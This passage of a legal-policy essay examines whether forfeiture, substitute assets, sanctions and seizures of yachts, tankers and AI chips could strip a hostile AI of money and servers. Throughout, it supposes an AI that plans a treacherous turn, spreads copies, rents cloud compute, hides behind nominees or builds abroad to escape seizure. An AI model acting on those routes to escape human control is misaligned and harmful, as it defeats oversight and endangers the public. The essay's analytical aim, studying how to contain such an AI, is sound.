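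Tracing let the victims claim only $4m of the $13m balance in the mixed account, because the other $6m of their money had left it. But a prosecutor can take that $4m as tainted property and then take $6m of the clean money to replace what left.

That leaves $3m in the account. The court can take this too, because the spender also paid $25m of the stolen money to the power company, the staff and the computing firm. They keep the money, but the spender still has to make up the amount. The court could add a money judgment for the remaining $22m, which the government can collect from anything the spender earns later. Courts regularly order such judgments, though only one forfeiture statute, on smuggling bulk cash, expressly provides for them.

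Substitute assets therefore address much of the concern about dissipation, but only if a convicted defendant still owns something. A court cannot currently convict an AI, although it might convict a company that ran one. Civil forfeiture does not require a conviction, but it generally has no provision for substitute assets like subsection (p). If the spender is an AI that no company ran, the government can pursue the servers but not the clean money in the account.

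A defendant may also give away property that did not come from the crime before being convicted. The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Charles William Mchan* (2003) concerned a marijuana dealer in North Carolina who had taken in $1,489,350 between 1984 and 1986. The trial judge first deducted his costs and his partner's share and ordered him to forfeit only $395,670, but the appeals court required forfeiture of the gross amount. McHan gave no credible account of where the money had gone, so the government sought his land and other assets instead. His wife and two sons objected that agreements signed in July 1988 had made much of this property theirs.

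The trial judge found that these were not genuine arm's-length deals. The appeals court then held that relation back covers substitute assets as well as tainted ones, so the government's claim dated from the drug sales and came before the family's. This rule is harsh for anyone who honestly accepts clean property as a gift from a person who later turns out to be a criminal. It may not last, since the Supreme Court has since described subsection (c) as applying only to tainted property. The process can also be slow. In McHan, the family's appeal ended about 17 years after the last drug sales in the indictment.

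### Accomplices who kept nothing

Prosecutors could also once make up for missing money by collecting from the richest member of a conspiracy, because many courts held each member liable for all of its proceeds. The Supreme Court ended this practice for section 853 in *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017).

Terry Honeycutt managed sales at his brother Tony's hardware store in Tennessee. He noticed some "edgy looking folks" buying a water purifier that contained iodine, and asked the police whether it could be used to make methamphetamine. An officer told him that it could, and that he should stop selling it if he felt uncomfortable. The store then sold more than 20,000 bottles over three years, for a profit of $269,751.98. Tony pleaded guilty and forfeited $200,000. The government sought the remaining $69,751.98 from Terry, though it accepted that he had no controlling interest in the store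 and did not stand to benefit personally.

All eight justices who took part ruled for Terry. Justice Sotomayor's opinion (on FindLaw) relies on the wording of subsection (a), which covers proceeds that "the person obtained". She gives the example of a student who earns $3,600 in a year delivering packages for a marijuana grower who earns $3m. Under the government's theory, the student would owe $3m. She adds that Congress let the government take untainted property only through subsection (p), and only from the defendant who originally acquired the tainted property.

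The ruling is fair to people like Terry, but it makes forfeiture less effective against a spender that works through helpers, because a wealthy accomplice who took a small fee forfeits only that fee. Some appeals courts have limited this effect by holding that accomplices who possessed or controlled the money can still be jointly liable.

### Clean money for a defence lawyer

A power to take untainted property after conviction is of little use if the defendant spends that property before the trial ends. Sila Luis, who ran health-care companies in Florida, faced charges of obtaining nearly $45m by fraud. The government said she had already spent almost all of it and sought to freeze her remaining $2m. At least some of that $2m was unconnected to the alleged fraud, and she wanted to use it to hire a lawyer.

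In 2016 five justices held that the Sixth Amendment right to counsel bars the government from freezing untainted money that a defendant needs to pay a lawyer of her choice. Justice Breyer's opinion for four of them compares the government to a creditor in a bankruptcy. Relation back makes the government something like a secured creditor for tainted property, with a claim on the property itself even before trial. For untainted property it is at most an ordinary unsecured creditor and can't yet claim any of the money as its own.

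In his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Luis v. United States*, Justice Kennedy wrote that the ruling "rewards criminals who hurry to spend" what they stole, which is nearly the same complaint Justice Ginsburg made in her *Montanile* dissent. He imagines a thief who steals $1m, wins another $1m in a lottery, keeps the two sums apart and then spends one of them. If the thief spends the lottery money, the government can freeze the stolen money, but if he spends the stolen money, he can use his winnings to hire a lawyer.

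He is right about the incentive, but the reward is limited to reasonable legal fees, and the government can still forfeit whatever is left after a conviction. A good defence lawyer might help a spender stay in business longer, but would not otherwise add much to the spender's power.

Section 853 itself has a wider gap, because its power to freeze property before trial covers only tainted property. The government could try to freeze Luis's clean money only because a separate statute on health-care and banking offences allowed it. In most other cases, a defendant who knows that an indictment is coming can keep spending clean money on lawyers or anything else until conviction.

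### Time limits

The main time limit for civil forfeiture, which drug and money-laundering cases borrow from customs law, protects a spender that hides what it did less than the bankruptcy look-back periods do. Under the U.S. Code, the government has five years from discovering the offence or two years from discovering the property's involvement to sue, whichever ends later. Time during which the property is concealed does not count towards the five years.

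The U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* gives the government five years from when its claim arose, unless Congress has set another limit. Criminal forfeiture requires a timely prosecution, which for most federal crimes must begin within five years of the offence. Ten years after a well-hidden fraud, the government might therefore still be able to sue the servers, but it could have lost the power to prosecute the spender and therefore to seek substitute assets.

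### Value-based confiscation in Europe

Under the American statute, a court must seek particular property first and can take other property of the same value only if one of the five conditions applies. The EU's 2024 directive on asset recovery and confiscation, which member states had until November 2026 to put into national law, requires that courts be able to confiscate either the proceeds and tools of the crime or other property of the same value after a final conviction. A country may limit the second option to cases where the first fails, as the United States does, or make it available from the start. If it is available from the start, a prosecutor would not have to explain where the spender's $100m had gone before asking for $100m of whatever the spender owned.

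The directive is milder than section 853 towards people who receive gifts. Under section 853, a recipient who paid nothing has no defence. The directive requires countries to allow confiscation from a third party who knew, or ought to have known, that the transfer was meant to avoid confiscation. A gift is evidence of this, but an honest recipient may be able to keep it. The directive sets a minimum, so countries may be stricter.

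It also requires confiscation without a conviction in some cases, such as when the suspect has died or fled. Another provision covers unexplained wealth, but only if the court is satisfied that the property came from crime committed within a criminal organisation.

### If the spender earned the money lawfully

Suppose that the spender earned its $100m by selling software. It paid its taxes, kept its promises and spent $90m as before, and nobody discovered that it was hostile until afterwards. It defrauded nobody, so there are no victims with money to trace. If it can pay its debts and wasn't trying to avoid any, a trustee has no transfers to undo. Without an offence, there is no date for the state's title to relate back to and no tainted property for substitute assets to replace. These rules therefore can't recover the $15m from the charities and political groups or take the spender's servers.

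Bad intentions alone are not a ground for taking someone's property. This is a serious weakness in every tool discussed so far, and an AI that planned a treacherous turn could exploit it.

#### Later crimes

If the spender later uses its servers to break into other computers, the servers may become forfeitable even though it bought them with lawfully obtained money, because federal computer-crime law covers equipment used in the offence as well as the proceeds. Only the machines involved could be forfeited on this ground, so the spender would keep its money in the bank and any servers it had not used in the offence.

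Under section 981(a)(1)(G) of title 18, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, the government can take all the assets, foreign or domestic, of anyone who plans or carries out a federal crime of terrorism against the United States, its residents or their property, even if the assets have no connection to the crime. The definition of such a crime covers a long list of offences, including some attacks on computers, if the offender meant to coerce the government or retaliate against it. An AI's attack on a power grid to force concessions might well qualify, though a court would first have to decide whether an AI, or only the company behind it, counts as an offender.

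The Congressional Research Service reports that the government seldom used this power at first but has used it more often in recent years, for instance against an oil tanker and its cargo as assets of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The power resembles the old forfeiture of a felon's whole estate. The Constitution allows that for treason only during the traitor's lifetime, and from 1790 until 1984 a statute ruled it out for other federal crimes. Courts have barely considered whether the modern version is valid. An owner could also argue that losing everything is an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment, but an owner who has attacked a country would find that argument hard to win.

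#### Sanctions and emergency powers

The President can use sanctions to freeze property in which a foreign person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Sanctions make lawfully acquired property forfeitable only if the owner evades them, which is a crime, and the property is involved in the evasion. American prosecutors seized the superyacht *Amadea* on this basis.

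The same sanctions law lets the President confiscate property outright when the country is at war or under foreign attack, but only if the owner is a foreign person, organisation or country that took part in the hostilities. Neither power fits an AI that an American company built and that earned its money in America, unless foreigners are involved.

The President can't seize private property just by declaring an emergency. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so.

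#### New legislation

Congress could ban hostile AIs from holding large amounts of computing power from now on and make anything held in breach forfeitable, though passing such a law would take time. The Constitution forbids Congress from making past conduct criminal, or from naming a particular owner and punishing it without a trial.

It could also authorise the government to buy the property without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment allows the state to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Paying a hostile spender the market price could work quite well as a way to reduce its power, though it would be a perverse way to punish the spender or compensate anyone. If the servers are now worth $25m, the spender loses machines that work without anyone's approval and receives a $25m bank balance, which it can use only while banks and sellers are willing to deal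 with it. Taxpayers pay the $25m, which is small compared with the damage a hostile AI might do.

These constitutional protections belong to persons, and American courts have not treated an AI as one. Companies have property rights, so an AI that owned its servers through a company could rely on those rights indirectly. Giving AIs property rights of their own, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would presumably give them some of these protections directly. Dropping the protections would make it hard to keep the benefits of that proposal, because an AI that expected to lose its lawful earnings on suspicion alone would have less reason to earn money lawfully.

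## Seizing yachts, aircraft and equipment

A forfeiture order changes who owns property, but officials must still take possession of it. When the property can sail or fly away, they usually take it first and argue about ownership later. They did this with the *Amadea*, a 348-foot yacht. Its owner lost the use of it in April 2022, but the US government could not sell it until September 2025.

### The *Amadea*

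The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire and senator, in April 2018. From then on, American banks and companies could not deal with his property without a licence. According to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture* (2023), he bought the yacht *Amadea* three years later. In September 2021 Millemarin, the company that held the title, agreed to sell the yacht for €225m to a Cayman Islands company less than a week old. Once the buyer had paid the first €45m, it could use the yacht and had to cover the running costs, but Millemarin kept the title.

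If the government is right that Kerimov was the buyer, he found a seller, a broker and a crew after three years on a public blacklist. That is some evidence against the idea that people can make a hostile actor's money useless by refusing to deal with that actor. The broker, Imperial Yachts of Monaco, allegedly offered its customers chains of shell companies to hide their ownership. The Treasury did not sanction the company until June 2022.

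Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the yacht Amadea spent 18 days sailing to Fiji. Ha (2022) reported speculation that it was heading for the Russian port of Vladivostok, where an American warrant would have been useless. Fijian police detained the yacht two days after it arrived, according to Marine Industry News' *Seized 106m superyacht Amadea sold at auction after US court ruling*. They were acting on an American request for mutual legal assistance, a procedure in which one country's authorities carry out another's court orders.

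Defence lawyers told the Fijian courts that the yacht belonged to Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the oil company Rosneft, who was not under sanctions. American officials conceded that his name was on the papers. But he was also the owner on paper of an even larger yacht, which they suspected was Vladimir Putin's, and they doubted that Khudainatov could afford both. Fortune (2022) put the pair at over $1bn. In June the Americans sailed the *Amadea* out of Fiji, and it ended up in San Diego.

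#### Forfeiture over the bills

The government did not file for forfeiture until October 2023. It based its case on the yacht's running costs and did not have to show that Kerimov had bought it with stolen money. People acting for him had allegedly paid for fuel, maintenance and fees in dollars through American banks, in breach of the sanctions. Under federal law, a sanctions breach is one of the crimes that can underlie money laundering, so the government could claim the yacht as property involved in laundering. The Justice Department argued that the *Amadea* could not have kept operating without these payments.

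The payments came to about $1.2m, according to AiSeek's *Ford O'Brien Landy petitions Supreme Court over $250 million yacht forfeiture rule* (2026). That is less than 1% of what the yacht later sold for.

The same reasoning could apply to anything that is expensive to keep running. A sanctioned owner must either let it decay or pay for its upkeep and give prosecutors grounds to seize it. But the theory requires a link to the United States. If Kerimov's associates had paid every bill in a currency other than dollars, through banks outside the United States, American prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

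#### The man who said he owned it

Khudainatov and Millemarin filed the only claim to the yacht. The government scheduled three sessions to question Khudainatov under oath, and he missed all of them. Once, he cited a medical emergency at 3 a.m. on the day the government's lawyers were due to travel. In *Findings of Fact and Conclusion of Law*, the trial judge, Dale Ho, excluded Khudainatov's written statement because nobody had been able to cross-examine him.

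On 10 March 2025, after a four-day hearing, Ho ruled that Khudainatov was only a nominee, or straw owner. His family had stopped using the yacht after the September 2021 agreement, and he had no evidence that he had paid for anything on it since. He therefore lacked standing, the right to have a court hear his claim. With no other claimant, the government won by default the next day, and Ho made the forfeiture final a week later.

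The government never had to prove at a trial that the yacht was Kerimov's. Ho thought the evidence pointed to Kerimov's family but noted that his decision did not depend on it. The Second Circuit took the same approach on appeal in *United States v. The M/Y Amadea* (1 June 2026). It reasoned that a straw owner cannot contest the forfeiture because he suffers no injury when the government takes the property.

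Hiding property behind a nominee creates a serious problem, because the real owner can defend it only by coming forward. In Kerimov's case, coming forward would have helped to prove the breach of sanctions.

The rule could be unfair to a genuine owner who kept poor records. Khudainatov's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether legal title is enough to contest a forfeiture. AiSeek reports that the appeals courts are evenly split on this question. Khudainatov is not a very sympathetic test case, because he missed three chances to testify.

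#### Upkeep and price

The US Marshals Service sold the yacht by sealed bids on 10 September 2025, without disclosing the price. Prime (2026), a Russian news agency, later reported a price of $187m, citing CNBC. Estimates of the yacht's value had ranged from $230m to more than $300m. The €225m (about $262m) paid in 2021 is probably the best guide to its value, because it was a purchase price rather than an estimate.

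YachtBuyer's *Seized 106m Superyacht Amadea Sold by U.S. Government After Prolonged Legal Battle* puts the cost of upkeep and transport at $32m. A Forbes (2026) investigation of the yachts that Western governments seized after the invasion puts upkeep at $36m. These estimates average $780,000 to $880,000 a month over the 41 months from the warrant to the sale. The government expects to be left with about $150m.

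The government lost more from the low sale price than it spent on upkeep. The yacht sold for roughly $75m less than its 2021 price, perhaps partly because buyers worried about the title. Khudainatov's appeal was still pending, and Vermillion Advisors (2025), a firm speaking for him, had warned that other countries might not recognise the sale.

In February 2024, prosecutors had asked to sell the yacht immediately, but Ho refused that June. A sale would have saved about $13m in upkeep, but it would also have deprived Khudainatov of the yacht before anyone had ruled on his ownership claim.

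### Where seizures fail

The *Amadea* is one of the few seizures that led to a sale. Officials had to find the yacht, catch it where a government would help them, take possession, establish a link to an offence, keep it in working order and find a buyer. Forbes counted at least 20 Russian-linked yachts, worth about $4.3bn, that eleven Western governments froze or seized after the invasion of Ukraine. Only four of these cases have led to forfeiture and three to a sale. Governments have quietly released two others to their owners.

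A superyacht is easier to find than to seize. In 2022 officials spotted a $300m yacht belonging to the fertiliser and coal billionaire Andrey Melnichenko in a creek in the United Arab Emirates. But the Emirates had not joined the Western sanctions, so knowing where it was did not help much. Proto Thema reported that Roman Abramovich, the former owner of Chelsea football club, got his yachts to Turkey.

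Italy seized the steel magnate Alexei Mordashov's yacht *Lady M*, worth $27m, eight days after the invasion of Ukraine. His much larger *Nord*, worth $500m, was at anchor in the Seychelles, outside American and EU jurisdiction (Fortune (2022)). Italy had therefore seized about 5% of the two yachts' combined value. An owner who expects seizure can choose the port in advance, and a spender that plans to turn hostile would know when to expect it.

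#### Proving the link

The 511-foot *Dilbar*, worth $600m, was in a German shipyard for a refit when the war began, so officials could easily find and hold it, but they had difficulty establishing who owned it. Outsiders have long linked the yacht to the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov, whose mother is called Dilbar, but he denies owning it. A trust holds the yacht, and its former beneficiaries include Usmanov's sister, whom the EU took off its sanctions list in 2025.

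The shipyard, Lürssen, had been paying millions to look after the yacht. It sued the German government to recover the money, arguing that the owner was not under sanctions. A Frankfurt court ruled in Lürssen's favour in April 2026.

Moving from a freeze to forfeiture generally requires proof of a crime, and many EU countries have no clear procedure for it. Forbes reports that Western governments have frozen $58bn of Russian oligarchs' assets of all kinds, but only about $3bn, or 5%, has been formally forfeited.

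#### Keeping it afloat

A yacht deteriorates quickly if nobody runs its engines and electrical systems. The *Luminosity* has been stuck in Montenegro since March 2022. Its original crew lost their jobs, and a yacht broker told Forbes that the unpaid replacements had taken the televisions and dining tables. Barnacles cover the hull, the teak decks are rotting, and the yacht has lost more than half its pre-war value of $275m.

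Italy has been more careful and has spent nearly $100m on the upkeep of four yachts. *Italian taxpayers are paying millions to keep Russian yachts afloat* (Nadeau, 2026) describes how one of them, Melnichenko's *Sailing Yacht A*, has spoiled the view from Trieste for more than four years. Forbes estimates the total cost of looking after the seized yachts at $390m, about 9% of their 2022 value.

Neither maintaining a seized yacht nor letting it rot is good value for taxpayers. But if the aim is to stop the owner using it, letting it rot works as well and is much cheaper.

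#### Selling it

The *Alfa Nero*, a 269-foot yacht, arrived in Antigua in March 2022. In August the United States sanctioned the Russian fertiliser magnate Andrey Guryev and named the yacht as his property. Local police and the FBI then boarded it under an Antiguan court order.

Antigua could not afford the $42,000 a week in fuel and maintenance for the yacht *Alfa Nero*, according to The Daily Upside. By March 2023 the yacht's sewage system had broken down and it was discharging untreated waste into the harbour. That month, Antigua passed a law allowing the government to sell any vessel that threatened the port or other ships. Officials declared the yacht abandoned and put it up for auction.

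Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, won the auction with a bid of $68m. He withdrew when Guryev's daughter, who said the yacht was hers, went to court. Antigua sold it in July 2024 for $40m to the Yildirim family, Turkish industrialists. After recovering $9m in upkeep, the government used the rest to pay its own debts. Antigua's legal shortcut allowed it to sell the yacht, but doubt about the title seems to have lowered the price by about $28m.

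The Yildirims had bought the *Axioma* two years earlier in a much simpler sale. After Gibraltar detained that yacht in March 2022, the sanctions on its owner put him in default on a $21m loan from JPMorgan. The loan was secured on the yacht, so the bank had it auctioned five months later without needing to prove a crime.

| Yacht | Detained | Sold | Earlier value | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
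| *Axioma* | March 2022 | August 2022 | $42m | $37.5m |
| *Alfa Nero* | August 2022 | July 2024 | $120m | $40m |
| *Amadea* | April 2022 | September 2025 | $262m | $187m |

The earlier values come from different sources and are not very reliable. For example, Fortune (2023) called the *Axioma* a $65m yacht, which would make its sale look much less successful.

#### Losing interest

Long cases also need governments that will persist with them. The Justice Department set up a task force called KleptoCapture in March 2022 to pursue sanctioned Russians' property, and the Attorney General promised to send the proceeds to Ukraine. President Trump disbanded the task force in February 2025, but prosecutors in New York still won the *Amadea* case a month later.

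The American government has still not obtained title to the *Tango*, a $90m yacht that Spanish police and American agents boarded in Mallorca on 4 April 2022. The yacht is still there, with a crew of about ten, and American taxpayers have spent roughly $14m on it. The task force's closure may have contributed to the delay, but the case had already gone on for almost three years by then.

None of the money from any of these yachts seems to have reached Ukraine.

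### A cargo plane and two oil tankers

Yachts are luxuries, so seizures of working equipment are more relevant to a spender that wants power. In June 2022 Argentina grounded a Boeing 747 cargo plane that Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, had transferred to a Venezuelan state carrier. The United States obtained a warrant for the plane the following month. It reached Florida in February 2024, about 20 months after it last carried cargo for its owners.

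American forces moved faster in January 2026, when they captured two oil tankers sailing under the Russian flag. The first, now called the *Era*, had evaded an American blockade of Venezuela, and the Coast Guard and special forces chased it across the Atlantic for weeks before capturing it south of Iceland. They took the second, the *Lileo*, in the Caribbean. Neither capture depended on the owner sending the ship to a friendly port.

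MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026) reports that the government had sold both ships for scrap by July. The process took about six months, compared with 41 months for the *Amadea*. A court authorised the sales even though the buyer's chief executive said he was not sure who had previously owned the ships. The price is not public.

The *Era* reached a scrapyard port in Bangladesh on 4 November, while its Russian owner was asking a court to intervene (The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026)). If the owner wins after the ship has been broken up, it can recover money at most. Scrapping is therefore risky for an owner who may turn out to be innocent. If the aim is to deprive a hostile actor of equipment, scrapping avoids years of upkeep costs and the risk that the equipment will be returned.

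### Losing the use and losing the title

Kerimov's family lost the use of the *Amadea* within days of its arrival in Fiji. Khudainatov's company lost title to the yacht 35 months after the American warrant, and the government waited another six months for the proceeds. The owners of the *Lady M* and the *Tango* have been without their yachts for more than four years, but no government has yet obtained title to either.

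Courts require less proof to freeze property temporarily than to forfeit it permanently. The lower standard is reasonable if the owner can get the property back in good condition. It is harder to defend when a freeze lasts four years and the yacht rots, since an innocent owner then suffers much of the harm of forfeiture without the government having to prove its case.

Legal title matters most for compensation, because the government must be able to sell a yacht before anyone can share out the proceeds. When the concern is power, the owner's use of the yacht matters more. Kerimov's wife and daughter took about four trips on the *Amadea*, bought for €225m, before police detained it. In Thompson's model of theft and retaliation, very little of the purchase's value survived the response, and this would have been true even if the government had never managed to sell the yacht.

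A productive asset can give its owner more than a yacht would in the same time. A tanker can earn money on every voyage before officials seize it, and the owner can spend those earnings. Seizing a tanker quickly therefore matters more than seizing a yacht quickly, and speed matters even more for anything that can do months of valuable work before officials arrive.

The yacht seizures are also little evidence of whether seizure can break a powerful actor. Bloomberg Government's *Russian Billionaire Can’t Scuttle $300 Million Yacht Forfeiture* (2026) puts Kerimov's fortune at $11.9bn, so the *Amadea* was worth about 2% of it, and losing the yacht hardly weakened him.

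Title to frozen equipment still has some bearing on power, because a freeze lasts only as long as a government maintains it. Sanctions can end, and a new administration may have other priorities. A spender, particularly an AI that does not age, might be willing to wait. It would have much less to gain by waiting if the government had already sold or scrapped the equipment.

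## Data centres and chips bought by an AI system

Several Russian billionaires kept their yachts by moving them to friendly ports before they could be seized. A data centre, a building full of servers with the power and cooling to run them, can't be moved this way. It would also be more useful to an AI than a yacht or a tanker, because an AI needs hardware to run.

### Finding a large site

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a database of the largest AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and satellite images. They then use the images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a useful independent check,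 because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own.

Construction also takes long enough for people to notice it. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Anyone can see the complex that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, on Epoch's online map. Epoch estimated that it had cost $18bn when TechSpot described the map.

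Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is already running. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put its cost at $9bn and the power available to its computing equipment at 237 megawatts. Running at that power around the clock, the equipment would use about as much electricity as 200,000 American homes. Epoch expects the site to reach 395 megawatts and $15bn by the third quarter of 2028.

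Some sites are several times larger. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch's figures from May 2026, puts the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.1 gigawatts and $35bn. Outside estimates differ on the site's rank but agree on its location. Epoch found it to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, as datacenterrichness notes in *Data Centers 2026*.

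In the $100m example, the spender paid $40m for servers and a building. At Omaha's cost per megawatt, that pays for about one megawatt, less than a two-hundredth of that site's capacity. A facility this small would not appear in Epoch's database. Investigators would look for it in the same records as other business property, such as server invoices, the land title and the electricity contract.

### Daily supplies

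The owner of a data centre also has to keep buying supplies and services to run it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things an AI operating worldwide would depend on. A data centre stops at once without power, and an owner who installs generators still needs fuel deliveries. Without cooling, it has to shut down within minutes. If it loses its network connection, it can keep computing but cannot send out the results. Chips and drives also fail, so a site with no spare parts gradually loses capacity.

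Officials can stop the machines by having the power company disconnect the site, long before they have proved who owns them. They would need legal authority, but the disconnection itself takes hours, whereas governments spent years trying to get title to yachts.

So the objection's premise that the spender's purchases work without anyone's cooperation is wrong for a large data centre.

### Chips that officials have seized

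The United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the best-documented seizures of AI hardware come from enforcing that rule. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that officials had seized more than $50m in Nvidia technology and cash. A Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160m of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The seizures, including the cash, came to roughly 30% of that.

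The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of four people who allegedly bought chips for export through Janford Realtor, a company that never dealt in property. Two shipments with a total of 400 A100 chips reached China. Officials in Florida stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer H200 chips, and prosecutors said they would seek forfeiture of the H200 chips.

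Malaysia, which smugglers have used as a transit country, began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were worth 52.9m ringgit (about $13m) and listed in the paperwork as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

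Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* gives the number of servers as 30, so each was worth about $400,000. The $40m in the example would buy at most a hundred. By then the authorities were closing in on a suspected smuggling syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

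These seizures were small next to what prosecutors think has got through. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5bn scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department alleges that he and a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office worked with brokers who had customers in China. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. The Houston seizure and the two Malaysian ones total about $75m, or 3% of the alleged $2.5bn.

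The cases show that governments have the power to seize AI hardware and sometimes do so, but also that a determined buyer can often get hardware that sellers are not supposed to supply. They are weaker evidence about machines already in use, because officials mostly seized chips on their way to a buyer, and none of the seizures seems to have involved a working data centre.

American courts cannot recover the 400 chips that reached China, because they have no power there. A spender could build in a country whose government would refuse to help American or European officials. But that government could then take the data centre itself whenever it valued the computing power more than the spender's business.

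### The example's servers after 18 months

Suppose officials seize servers and a building 18 months after the spender bought them for $40m, and they would now sell for $20m. The victims get back at most $20m, less the costs of storage and sale. The spender keeps whatever the machines produced in those 18 months but loses their future output, and cannot use the sale proceeds to replace them.

A long court case would cost the victims more with servers than it did with yachts. If the property in the example kept losing half its value every 18 months, a 41-month delay after seizure, as with the *Amadea*, would reduce the $20m to about $4m. The building and land would probably hold their value better, so the figure might be somewhat higher. Judge Ho refused an early sale of the *Amadea*, but servers, unlike a yacht, can't be preserved by maintenance because they become obsolete. Prosecutors would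 therefore have a good argument for selling the servers at once and holding the cash until the court decided who owned them.

Selling the seized servers would give the buyer working machines, which is a drawback if the aim is to take computing power away from a hostile AI. Officials would have to erase the drives, which may hold a copy of the AI, and make sure the buyer was not acting for the AI. Scrapping the servers would avoid the risk but raise no money for the victims.

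### Rented machines and copied models

An AI can rent computing from a cloud company instead of buying hardware. Officials then have nothing to forfeit, because the machines belong to the cloud company. Part of the $25m that the spender paid at market price went on rented computing. However, renting makes the AI easier to cut off, because the cloud company can usually end the service within minutes and without a court order once it learns whom it is serving.

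A more serious difficulty is that an AI model is a file that can be copied, so seizing the example's servers would destroy the AI only if they held every copy. The seizure would still reduce the amount of work the AI can do, because a copy needs hardware to run on, and work that kept a hundred servers busy still needs about a hundred servers.

Small clusters scattered over many places are also much harder to find than one large site.

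Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) draw the same distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which considers what a government could do about an AI operating on its own. They think shutting it down is relatively straightforward technically if it is running only in data centres, but they are not sure anybody could do it if the AI has spread widely over personal computers. For that case, they suggest researching drastic measures, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

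They would prefer to stop an AI from spreading in the first place. One proposal is for cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing websites to check their customers' identities more strictly. Another is a publicity campaign asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. Both are meant to get sellers to refuse the AI's money sooner.

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They say there are not yet even working prototypes for chips that report their own location or for monitoring consumer computers. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it will become harder as more chips go into use.

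Gruetzemacher splits the response to an AI that is resisting human control into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by denying it the infrastructure it needs, and can succeed even if some copies survive. Threat neutralisation must then deal with those copies before the infrastructure returns to normal use, because a copy left on a dispersed device could otherwise start again. The mildest containment measures isolate particular systems, stronger ones shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and the most extreme shut down electricity and factories, which could kill many people, for example by cutting the power to life-support equipment.

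Dispersing the servers limits what seizure can do, but it also makes them less useful for training large models. Training requires many chips to exchange data constantly, which they do poorly over slow connections. An AI would get the most computing power from the $40m by putting the servers in one building, where officials could find them most easily.

### An owner who need not be guilty

An AI is not a person in American law, so a human or a company must hold title to its servers. Often this would be an honest company whose AI bought the machines through the company's account. The quickest remedy is then to tell the company, which can switch the machines off without a court order.

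If the owner is absent or unhelpful, the government can sue the machines themselves in an *in rem* action. The Justice Department's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2026) names two shipping containers and their contents as the defendants, and a complaint could name a hundred servers in the same way. The department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* relies on a statute that makes property forfeitable if it derives from the proceeds of wire fraud, which would cover servers bought with the spender's $100m.

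As in any civil forfeiture, the government would not have to convict the AI or the person who holds the title, and only a genuine owner could use the innocent-owner defence. The AI could not file a claim, because only persons can. If its human allies did not file one either, the government would win by default, as it did with the *Amadea*.

The government must prove that an offence took place, and Congress wrote the fraud statutes for persons and companies. If an AI deceived people entirely on its own initiative, its allies' lawyers could argue that nobody had committed fraud. A court might well get around this argument, for instance by holding the company that ran the AI responsible, but this would be harder if no company ran it.

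Legal title matters less for cryptocurrency, which some agents already control directly. *In rem* law could in principle apply to it, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* points out that victims may have no clear way to get such funds confiscated.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Three recent proposals would use property to influence an AI before it does any harm, because an AI that owns or at least controls property has something to lose.

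#### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A human would own the company and have to disclose that ownership, but AIs would run it. An AI could act for the company only by using a secure digital certificate, and could give other AIs limited permissions. For example, one AI might be allowed to spend up to $100, while another could view the network settings but not change them.

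The company would be bound by anything an AI did with its certificate, even if that AI acted against the wishes of the AI in charge. This would give the AI in charge a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A court could award damages against the company without working out how many copies were involved in a fraud or which of them had the idea. The company would then have less money and computing power for whatever its AIs were trying to do.

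The certificates would also help anyone trying to recover money that has already been spent. Each action would leave a signed record of who authorised it, so if the spender had bought its $40m of servers through an A-corp, investigators could identify the company and its human owner from the purchase. A seller who failed to check for a certificate might share liability for the harm.

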